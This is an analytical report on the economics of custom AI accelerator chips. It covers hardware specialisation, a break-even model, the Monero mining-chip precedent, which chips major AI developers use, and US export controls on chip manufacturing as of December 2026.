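Hooker argues that specialised accelerators could repeat this pattern. Researchers have to test a new idea on the chips they have. If it runs slowly, they can't try it on a large scale, where its advantages might appear, and they may abandon it. Chip companies then see no demand for hardware that would suit the idea. They need several years of sales from each design, so they prefer to design for models with a proven commercial use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the lottery also speeds up research on the ideas that do fit. It suggests that text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once, may suffer from a lack of efficient hardware.

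If this is right, the evidence for the third premise is weaker than it looks. Most well-known algorithms run well on GPUs or TPUs partly because researchers developed them on those chips. Nobody can count the algorithms that would have needed different chips, because most of them are unknown.

In *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, Beren (2023) argues against Hooker, while admitting to overstating the case for effect. Beren claims that successful methods apply general principles of intelligence in whatever form suits the hardware. Brains and GPUs learn in broadly similar ways, but brains have little energy and use sparse connections, while GPUs have plenty of power and use large, dense matrices. The same principle can therefore succeed on either. Beren also argues that the success of GPUs is not arbitrary, because physical limits on moving and storing data largely determine what an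 efficient chip looks like.

This is a strong reply because researchers often rewrite an idea to suit the hardware, so one that runs badly at first may survive in another form. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe how they turn all sorts of problems into chains of matrix multiplications. The move from recurrent networks to transformers is another example. Both can translate and summarise text, but transformers do it in a form that parallel chips handle well.

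Beren's argument doesn't show that the rewritten form is as good as the original. Beren accepts that GPUs often use a great deal of dense arithmetic to do what a brain does with much less, and that researchers have barely explored the alternatives. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg warn that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence reduces to matrix multiplication. To compare the two forms fairly, researchers would have to develop the same idea on hardware that suits it and on hardware that doesn't, with similar effort on each. Hooker acknowledges that such comparisons are hard to make, and they have since become more expensive. In 2020, Hooker put the cost of a new chip at $30 million to $80 million, and Verkor now estimates $400 million.

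If Beren is right, a developer without a custom chip loses little, because they can usually find a version of an algorithm that runs well on a GPU. But if Hooker is right, the losses from a long restriction on new kinds of chips would be very hard to measure, because they would involve algorithms that nobody had developed far enough to compare.

### Chips for one type of model, or for one model

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg propose calling a chip too specialised if it can't adapt to new approaches as they appear. Some companies have deliberately built such chips to gain speed.

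In 2024, the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers, and only for inference. Because the chip had to support only one type of algorithm, its designers could replace most of the control circuitry with arithmetic circuits. Etched claimed that Sohu would run at more than 90 percent of its peak speed, compared with about 30 percent for a GPU. That difference alone would make it about three times as fast as a GPU with the same peak. TechRadar's *Transformers would take over the world* noted that Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks.

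Etched's later products appear to be less restricted. Converge Digest reported in June 2026 that, according to the company, its systems were running Mamba as well as transformers such as Llama and Qwen. Mamba isn't a transformer, because it condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of using attention. Etched either made the design more flexible after 2024 or found a way to run Mamba with the operations the design already supported. Its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, received a rack in July 2026, according to Etched (2026). A chip that could run only transformers would have missed part of the market in the two years since the Sohu announcement.

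Taalas went further with the HC1, which runs only Llama 3.1 8B. The chip stores the weights in the same place as the circuits that use them, which avoids the main limit in the roofline example, fetching weights from separate memory. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports that the HC1 uses a tenth as much power as a chip from Cerebras, which also makes very fast inference chips. But the model dates from July 2024, as Willison (2026) points out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, so it was 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip.

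The table compares what a developer would need in order to run something new on each kind of chip.

| Chip | New weights for the same model | A new transformer | A different type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU or recent TPU | Load them | New kernels at most | New kernels, with a risk of a poor fit |
| Jalapeño | Load them | New kernels at most | New kernels, with a greater risk of a poor fit |
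| Sohu, as announced | Load them | Possible if the changes are small | Another chip |
| HC1 | Small adjustments only; otherwise two new metal layers | New metal layers, perhaps a new platform | Probably a new platform |

The third premise therefore holds for GPUs, TPUs and chips like Jalapeño, but not for the HC1. A developer that relied entirely on chips like the HC1 would face a manufacturing delay with every new model. AMD's planned combined systems would reduce this problem, because customers could run a new model on the GPUs while they wait for a chip made for it.

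## When developers build a chip and when they buy one

GPUs, TPUs and chips like Jalapeño can run most new algorithms, so developers rarely need to build a chip to run one. They build chips mainly to do the same work with less money or electricity. A developer pays for the design first and saves nothing until the chip is in use, and by then better chips than today's may be available to buy.

### What will be on sale when the chip arrives

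Suppose engineers start developing a chip that will do twice as much work per dollar as the best product on sale that day. If rival products get 1.4 times as good each year, the new chip will be 2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43 times as good as its rivals after one year and 2 ÷ 1.4² = 1.02 times as good after two, an advantage that hardly justifies developing it.

The measured rate is faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. For each quarter, it divides the total peak computing power of the chips sold by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical trend at about 30 percent a year.

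| Yearly improvement in rival products | Advantage after 1 year | Advantage after 2 years | Rivals catch up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (historical trend) | 1.54 | 1.18 | 2.6 years |
| 36% (low end of recent estimate) | 1.47 | 1.08 | 2.3 years |
| 40% (example above) | 1.43 | 1.02 | 2.1 years |
| 49% (recent estimate) | 1.34 | 0.90 | 1.7 years |
| 66% (high end of recent estimate) | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1.4 years |

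If rival products improve by 49 percent a year, they overtake the chip after about 21 months. Jalapeño should take 22 months from initial design to first deployment and about 34 months to reach volume. The average product would become 2.1 times as good in 22 months and 3.1 times as good in 34. To cut costs by 30 percent at volume, a chip on Jalapeño's schedule would need to be about 4.4 times as good per dollar as the products on sale when its design began.

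A custom chip benefits from much of the same progress, which makes that target easier to meet. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin both use HBM4 memory and the same generation of TSMC's process. A developer that builds its own chip also avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, although it still has to pay its design partner's.

Epoch AI's price data show how large the difference in margins can be. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell GPU, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 1.9 times as much. These figures use Nvidia's selling price, but for Google and Amazon they use an estimate of what each company pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more for a TPU, and the estimate leaves out Google's spending on design.

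The TPU's lead also shrank quickly. In the third quarter of 2024, the v6e was 6.3 times as good per dollar as the H100, then Nvidia's main product. Five quarters later, the GB300 had reduced that lead to 2.5 times.

Such sudden changes make it risky to forecast from a smooth trend. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A team that started in early 2023 and aimed for twice the H100's performance per dollar would still have had a chip 1.8 times as good as the H100 on that measure in the third quarter of 2024. One quarter later, the same chip would have been about 7 percent worse than Nvidia's newest product, the GB200.

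Peak figures may even understate how fast rivals improve. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A custom chip can improve in the same way, but only if its owner keeps improving the software.

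Jalapeño shows how much a custom chip's advantage depends on what it is compared with. It easily beat Blackwell GPUs, but Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison. By their account, a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a Blackwell-based GB200 system. Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than Rubin, but the two were almost level on output per dollar, counting both purchase and running costs.

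Jalapeño could improve on that result because, unlike Rubin, it was tested without speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Shan and colleagues say the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five. If OpenAI achieved a threefold cut, and rivals improved at the measured rate until the end of 2027, Jalapeño would still be about 1.8 times as good per dollar when it reached volume. However, Nvidia's software for Rubin was also immature in August and could improve faster than that rate.

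### A break-even model

A simple formula compares the savings from one chip design with its development cost:

expected saving = sA(e^(−hL) − e^(−h(L+T))) ÷ h

A is what the developer would spend each year, without the chip, on work the chip can do. The chip would cut that spending by a share s if it kept its full advantage. L is the lead time in years, T is the number of years the chip stays in service, and h is the yearly rate at which the advantage is lost. After t years, the developer saves at a rate of sAe^(−ht) a year. The formula adds up these savings from the chip's arrival at time L to its retirement at time L + T.

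The advantage may fade gradually as models drift away from what the designers expected, or vanish at once when a new algorithm replaces the old one. If such replacements happen at random, h times a year on average, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−ht). The expected saving is the same in both cases.

The example below uses illustrative values of 0.3 for s, $1 billion for A and three years for T. The development cost of $500 million is also illustrative and is somewhat above Verkor's estimate for a new chip. The narrow chip has an h of 0.35, so it loses about 30 percent of its remaining advantage each year. The flexible chip has an h of 0.1 and loses about 10 percent.

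| Lead time | Saving, narrow chip | Yearly spending needed to break even | Saving, flexible chip | Yearly spending needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $393 million | $1.3 billion | $704 million | $0.7 billion |
| 2 years | $277 million | $1.8 billion | $637 million | $0.8 billion |
| 3 years | $195 million | $2.6 billion | $576 million | $0.9 billion |

With $1 billion of yearly spending, the narrow chip loses money even if it arrives after one year, while the flexible chip makes money even if it arrives after three. Cutting the lead time from two years to one adds $116 million to the narrow chip's saving. Making the chip flexible adds $360 million without changing the lead time.

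Flexible chips are usually somewhat less efficient, so they may have a lower s. But with a two-year lead time, a flexible chip that cuts costs by 13 percent saves as much in total as a narrow one that starts with a 30 percent advantage. This is a good reason for OpenAI to have built a general inference chip.

The value of s should come from comparing the chip with the products that will be on sale when it arrives. A 30 percent saving makes the chip 1.43 times as good per dollar. If that saving were measured against today's products, rivals improving at 49 percent a year would cancel the lead in about 11 months, before the chip existed. If s already accounts for the expected improvement in rival products, h should cover only changes in algorithms and unforeseen improvements.

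The project may also fail. The flexible chip with a two-year lead time needs at least a 79 percent chance of success to cover its cost, unless the developer can cancel early and keep some of the money. According to Shan and colleagues, first-generation chips are generally uncompetitive, so a newcomer should not assume odds that good.

Money saved later is also worth less than money spent now. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the flexible chip's saving falls from $637 million to $454 million. If the developer spends the $500 million evenly over the two years of development, the present value of that cost is about $453 million, so the chip barely breaks even.

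Growth in the developer's spending increases the saving from a narrow chip. The formula keeps A constant, but if spending grew 42 percent a year, the growth would exactly offset the chip's loss of advantage, and the saving would be $900 million whatever the lead time. A fast-growing developer can therefore justify a chip that looks too expensive for the developer's current spending.

Some developers have been growing much faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing as $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. It gives OpenAI's as $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion for the same years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

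With a two-year lead time, the narrow chip would have had to handle 72 percent of Anthropic's computing at its 2024 level of spending, but only 27 percent a year later. It would have to handle less than 4 percent of OpenAI's computing at its 2026 level of spending. A developer of OpenAI's size can move one large, fairly stable job, such as inference, to its own chip and leave everything else on GPUs. A company that spends $100 million a year could not recover the cost even if the chip did all the company's computing for free for three years.

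The model also gives a rough estimate of the loss in the fourth premise of the lead-time argument. If OpenAI could move a tenth of its 2026 spending, $5 billion a year, to the narrow chip, it would save about $1.4 billion over the chip's life, or $0.9 billion after the development cost. A ban on building the chip would therefore raise the cost of that work over three years by about 6 percent. The loss could be many times larger for an algorithm that ran badly on every existing chip, because s would be much higher.

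A developer may also build a chip to get lower prices from its suppliers. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that credible alternatives help the company keep suppliers' prices in check. The savings can cover the chip's cost even if the developer makes few units. For example, a 2 percent discount on $50 billion of purchases would save $1 billion.

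Electricity may matter more than either. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data-centre power, not money or floor space. If a site can draw only a fixed amount of power, a chip that does 25 percent more work per watt gives its owner 25 percent more output to sell. The formula leaves out this benefit unless the developer counts the extra output as a saving.

### Monero and purpose-built mining chips

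Cryptocurrency mining is a test of how specialized chips fare when the algorithm keeps changing. Miners compete to perform a set calculation and earn coins roughly in proportion to their share of the network's total speed. A chip built for that calculation can be far more efficient than a general-purpose processor. The developers of the cryptocurrency Monero wanted people to be able to mine with ordinary computers, so they decided to change the calculation whenever purpose-built chips appeared.

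In March 2018 Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining machines, announced the Antminer X3 for Monero. It was rated at 220,000 calculations a second using 550 watts. A good graphics card of the time managed about 2,000 using 150 to 200 watts, so the X3 was roughly 30 times as efficient. Monero changed its algorithm about three weeks after the announcement.

| Date | Change to Monero's algorithm | What followed |
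|---|---|---|
| April 6, 2018 | First modified version | The network's speed fell by more than half |
| October 18, 2018 | Second modified version | New purpose-built chips were probably mining by the end of December |
| March 9, 2019 | Version with a calculation that varies from block to block | The network's speed again fell by more than half |
| November 30, 2019 | RandomX, which runs randomly generated programs | Bitmain announced a dedicated machine in 2023 |

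The drop in April 2018 suggests that purpose-built chips had been mining in secret before Bitmain announced the X3. The next chips appeared quickly. In February 2019, the pseudonymous analyst MoneroCrusher studied the numbers that miners submit with each solution and found patterns typical of a single type of machine. MoneroCrusher estimated that these machines provided about 85 percent of the network's speed and had arrived around the end of December, about 11 weeks after the October change. The public analysis came about five weeks after the chips arrived, and the March change made them useless for Monero after roughly ten weeks of use.

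Eleven weeks is too short to design and manufacture a complex chip from scratch. The manufacturer may have adapted an earlier design, or made the chip flexible enough to handle small changes to the algorithm. It could also have started before October, since Monero's programmers worked in public. Some of the machines may have used FPGAs.

The modified versions of 2018 and early 2019 therefore each protected Monero from specialized chips for only a few months. RandomX lasted longer because it makes miners run programs that use most of the features of an ordinary processor, so a chip that runs them well has to resemble one. Bitmain's 2023 machine, the Antminer X5, is rated at 212,000 calculations a second at 1,350 watts, which is close to the efficiency of a good desktop processor. RandomX removed most of the advantage that a specialized chip could have, and Monero's developers no longer had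 to change the algorithm every six months.

In the break-even model, Monero's h was about 1.8 because its algorithm changed every six or seven months on average. A chip with Jalapeño's lead time of 22 months would have had less than a 4 percent chance of arriving before the next change. Mining chips could still be profitable because they were simpler, took much less time to make and had an advantage of 30 times instead of 1.4, which can make even ten weeks of use worthwhile.

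AI chips face a milder version of this problem. Monero's developers chose their changes to defeat purpose-built chips, whereas AI researchers usually prefer algorithms that run well on the chips they already have. After a change, a Monero chip was useless on the network, although its owner could still mine a few much less valuable spin-off coins that kept the old algorithm. An AI accelerator can usually run a new model, though less efficiently. All Monero miners also had to switch on the same day, while an AI company can keep serving an old model for years. Of the AI chips covered so far, only the HC1, which has one model fixed in its circuits, is nearly as vulnerable to such changes as a mining chip.

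### The chips that developers use now

Nvidia still supplies most of the world's new AI computing power. Voronoi gives the amounts shipped in the fourth quarter of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Chip designer | Shipped, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

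Google and Amazon together supplied about 26 percent. Nvidia's share of spending was larger, at least 80 percent in the same quarter according to Epoch AI's price data. The difference comes partly from Nvidia's margins and partly from Epoch AI valuing the TPU and Trainium at production cost.

The share of custom chips has probably grown since. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. That is also about twice what Google shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that ASIC-based machines will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026, and that custom-chip shipments will grow 44.6 percent over the year, compared with 16.1 percent for GPUs.

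The next table shows what the main developers had at the end of 2025. The figures for the four owners include chips they rent to others, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is mostly counted twice.

| Company | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Main chips | Its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million, owned | TPU, some Nvidia | Almost 4 million H100-equivalents |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million, owned | Nvidia, some AMD | Few, not counted |
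| Amazon | About 2.5 million, owned | Nvidia, Trainium | Over a third of the total |
| Meta | About 2.25 million, owned | Nvidia, AMD | Hundreds of thousands of chips, not counted |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million, rented | Nvidia | None in use |
| Anthropic | 1.1 to 1.3 million, rented | Trainium, TPU, Nvidia | None in use |

The Google figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and longform.social reports Epoch AI's totals for the other three owners. Google is the only one of the four that gets most of its computing power from its own chips. Its very large and varied internal demand, decade of experience and flexible design are the conditions that the break-even model favours. Google also spreads the development cost over outside customers. About half of its machine-learning computing power goes to Google Cloud, which includes business use of Google's own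 Gemini models.

Amazon's reliance on its own chips is harder to measure. Longform.social's report that Trainium supplies about half of Amazon's computing power looks too high. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own figures. Each chip is equivalent to about 0.66 H100s, so 1.4 million provide the equivalent of 0.9 million H100s, or 37 percent of Amazon's total.

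Meta and Microsoft mostly buy their AI chips. Epoch AI leaves the chips they design themselves out of its totals and says both companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon. Meta describes its approach as a portfolio, because "no single chip" can meet all its needs. It argues that companies usually design GPUs for training large models, the most demanding job, and that such GPUs are often less cost-effective for inference. Meta optimised its next two chips for inference first, and it buys or rents other companies' hardware for much of its other work. In late 2025 it began signing large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

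OpenAI has used mainly Nvidia GPUs, which it rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, but it is adding other suppliers and its own chip. Friar names AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Cerebras among its partners. She says OpenAI partners with others where that is faster and builds where designing the chip and the model together gives a real advantage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI announced plans in October to buy TPUs, even though its own chip, Jalapeño, was close to deployment. Even with a successful first chip, a company can't produce enough units soon enough to stop buying hardware from others.

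### Renting another company's custom chip

Anthropic gets specialised chips from cloud companies instead of developing its own. At the end of 2025, Trainium2 chips accounted for around half of its electrical capacity, according to Epoch AI, and TPUs and Nvidia GPUs made up the rest. Anthropic gets some of the savings of a custom chip without the development cost, and its lead time is the cloud company's delivery time. The supplier gets a large customer that helps pay for the design.

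There is some evidence that renting custom chips is cheaper. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet it ended the year with about 74 percent as much electrical capacity. Epoch AI suggests cheaper chips as one possible reason. But Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium2 does less work per watt than a Blackwell GPU. The capacity figure also comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. The comparison is consistent with large savings from renting custom chips but doesn't prove them.

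Money also influenced the choice. 新智元's *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026) recounts that Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic in 2023, when it was short of both cash and chips, and expected it to use their hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2026 that he had been wrong not to appreciate how much money such a company needed. Nvidia's share of Anthropic's computing power is 10 percent, according to the article's headline.

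Huang also called Anthropic an exception and attributed all the growth of the TPU and Trainium to it. The claim about growth is nearly true of Trainium, since Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used about 58 percent of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. It is wrong about the TPU, because Anthropic would have used only about a sixth of Google's TPU capacity even if all its chips other than Trainium had been TPUs.

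Huang's claim may describe the next few years better. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. By September, Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* was describing 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in the next year and another 10 the year after. Parekh reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing ties roughly $400 billion of its commitments to TPUs. But Anthropic will not be the only large outside customer, because OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and Oracle has decided to rent them out.

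Renting weakens the case for building a custom chip because the alternative is now often another company's custom chip. If a TPU already saves a developer 25 percent compared with an Nvidia GPU, its own chip, at 30 percent, would save only another 5 percent of the original GPU bill. The developer in the break-even example would then need six times as much spending to cover the same development cost.

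Researchers outside the largest companies have less reason to leave Nvidia. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the accelerators named in AI papers and finds that Nvidia's remain the default. Most new algorithms will therefore probably first run on off-the-shelf GPUs, consistent with the third premise.

### Delayed and cancelled programmes

Several large companies have started developing chips that arrived late or that they never used widely. Reuters reported that Meta cancelled an early inference chip in 2022 after it did badly in a small trial, and then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. Meta lost some time and the money it had spent on development, but its services kept running because it could buy replacements. This fallback is less reliable during a shortage, when GPUs are harder to get.

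The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's second accelerator, code-named Braga, would miss its 2025 target by at least six months, partly because of late design changes and staff departures. It also reported that the chip would fall well short of Blackwell. Microsoft introduced the chip as the Maia 200 in January 2026. At the measured trend, rival products become 22 percent better per dollar in six months, so a delay of that length would reduce a chip's savings from 30 percent to about 15 percent.

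In August 2025 Tesla stopped developing chips for Dojo, its custom system for training self-driving software, and disbanded the team. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it made no sense to divide the company's resources between two quite different chip designs. In January 2026 he announced that work on a third Dojo chip would resume. Smaller developers face the same problem of dividing their engineers, but they usually can't resume a project after dropping it.

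Jalapeño's schedule has slipped too, despite its reputation for speed. In early 2025, TechSpot reported that mass production was expected to begin in 2026 and that the design could both train and run models. The chip OpenAI unveiled was for inference, and Shan and colleagues now expect most of its output at the end of 2027. The narrower scope may have helped the schedule, since a training chip has to do more.

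Meta says that the hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips it has deployed are more cost-efficient than general-purpose chips for recommending posts and choosing advertisements. Shan and colleagues, however, describe Meta's current chip programme as "not getting off the ground".

The two accounts mostly measure different things. When Meta introduced the MTIA 200 in 2024, it listed the chip's peak speed as 354 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about 18 percent of an H100's. At that speed, 500,000 of them would equal about 90,000 H100s, or 4 percent of the computing power Meta had bought from Nvidia and AMD by the end of 2025. Hundreds of thousands of the chips can therefore succeed at recommendation and still provide a small share of Meta's computing power. Peak arithmetic speed somewhat understates their value, because recommendation models depend heavily on memory.

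Meta has yet to show that its chips work well for large language models, which is probably what Shan and colleagues meant. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Hock Tan of Broadcom, which earns money from Meta's custom chips, says that shipments of them are increasing. When the MTIA 450 arrives in early 2027, it will compete with Rubin, TPU 8i and the first large batches of Jalapeño.

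## Export controls on having AI chips made

The break-even model assumes that a developer can choose between buying a chip and having one made. Chinese companies often can't do either. The United States has restricted the supply of chips to Huawei since 2020 and to other Chinese companies since 2022, so China provides most of the evidence on what developers do when they lose these options.

### Sales, manufacturing and equipment

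A government can restrict the sale of finished accelerators, the manufacture of a customer's design, or the sale of the machines that make chips.

| What is restricted | Options it removes | Options it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of finished chips | The fastest foreign GPUs and TPUs | Slower foreign chips, own designs made abroad, domestic chips, rental abroad |
| Manufacture of a customer's design | Advanced chips made to order by TSMC or Samsung | Permitted foreign chips, older processes, domestic foundries, rental abroad |
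| Sale of chip-making equipment | New advanced factories at home | Permitted foreign chips, foreign foundries, machines already installed |

A manufacturing restriction can stop start-ups that sell accelerators to any buyer from having their chips made, as well as companies that design custom chips for their own data centres, because both send their designs to a foundry.

The restrictions also take effect at different speeds. A sales ban works immediately. A manufacturing ban works just as quickly on a chip already in production, but has no effect for a year or more on a chip still being designed. A ban on chipmaking equipment takes longest, because existing factories keep running.

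### The rules of 2020, 2022 and 2023

US export controls can apply to chips made at a Taiwanese foundry through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can cover a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American technology, software or machines, as every advanced foundry does.

In May 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, applied the rule to Huawei's designs. Foundries using American equipment then needed a licence to make chips designed by Huawei or its listed affiliates. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed for general sale until August, when BIS extended the rule to almost any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the deal.

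The October 2022 controls covered all of China and required a licence for chips above a performance limit, whether a Chinese company bought them finished or had them made. A chip was over the limit if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100 GPU did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its connection ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same score but a slower connection that put it under the limit.

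According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), officials learned that some permitted chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. In October 2023, they dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, the score per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, below the lowest limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

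The 2023 rule also put 13 Chinese organisations involved in AI chips on the Entity List, which subjects them to extra licence requirements. Under the rule, a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign to foundries that it probably needed a licence. In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM itself.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

A foundry can't easily tell from a layout how fast a finished chip will be, and its contract may forbid it to examine the design closely. BIS also found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limit. BIS therefore shifted the burden of proof in January 2025.

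The rule covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, as well as any with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in modern processes. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, the rule presumes that it is a restricted data-centre accelerator. The exporter then needs a licence for any destination in the world unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

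- A designer that BIS has approved or authorised designed the chip.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it is below the transistor limit.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and gives the same attestation.

The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. OpenAI was not on it, though its design partner Broadcom was. Companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent could not apply. Designers from Taiwan and many US allies counted as authorised until April 13, 2026 if they gave the foundry information to report to BIS. After that date, they also had to apply for approval, and applying gave them authorised status for only 180 days. The list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including TSMC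 and Samsung.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from a Washington think tank, describes the change from 50 billion as an expansion of the controls. Foundries don't count the transistors one by one. They use an approximation:

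approximate count = transistors that fit in a square millimetre on that process × area of the die

TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million transistors in a square millimetre, so a package with about 330 square millimetres of silicon holds 30 billion. The HC1, at 815 square millimetres, is about two and a half times that size. At 16 nanometres, where the density is about 30 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors need about 1,000 square millimetres, more than a lithography machine can print as one die. A Chinese designer could therefore still have ordered a modest 7-nanometre chip or a large 16-nanometre one from a foreign foundry, as long as the chip also stayed within the performance limits.

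### What is in force in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the foundry rule on November 19, 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that designers in certain countries now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. South Korea's Electronic Times reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) that foundries and packagers can no longer use transistor counts to do this for designers located in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia, other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only approved or authorised designers can still avoid a licence, and Chinese companies can't become either.

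TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Until then, some Chinese AI chip designers had used its 7-nanometre process. They can still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption also covers phone chips. An industry source in 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, expects the United States to license them but warns that waiting for licences could disrupt production.

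There had been some doubt about whether the 2025 rule still applied, because its worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) asked BIS to settle the matter and noted that TSMC and other foundries appeared to have obeyed the foundry rule throughout. The November rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and keeps the presumption.

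The rules on finished chips, by contrast, have partly loosened. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips, and began judging each application on its merits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States at the time. According to the text in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of its shipments to American users. The November rule's summary lists no change to this policy. Even so, Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips since 2025, and H200 sales to China had stalled by March 2026.

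| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Performance limits on finished chips for China | In force |
| Sales of the H200 and weaker chips | Case-by-case licences, with a volume cap |
| Presumption about advanced designs | In force, and stricter for Chinese designers since November 19 |
| Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Licence needed, as BIS confirmed on May 31 |
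| Large-scale rental abroad to Chinese companies | Licence needed since November 19 |
| Extension of Entity List controls to listed companies' affiliates | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether the rules on foreign subsidiaries had ever had a gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) describes the suspension of the affiliates rule.

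Congress has considered further controls. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on rented computing into law, and a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are. These bills concern finished chips and cloud services, not foundry orders. Any that are not enacted will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

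### What Chinese designers lost

| Designer | Chip made or planned abroad | What the rules stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend 910 (2019), TSMC, 7 nanometres | All TSMC production for Huawei after mid-September 2020 |
| Alibaba | Hanguang 800 (2019), TSMC, 12 nanometres | Designs above the limits of October 2022 |
| Baidu | Kunlun (2020), Samsung, 14 nanometres | Some shipments from Samsung in November 2026 |
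| ByteDance | An inference chip planned for 2026, in talks with Samsung | Some shipments from Samsung in November 2026 |
| Biren, a Shanghai start-up | BR100 (2022), TSMC, 7 nanometres | TSMC production in October 2022 |

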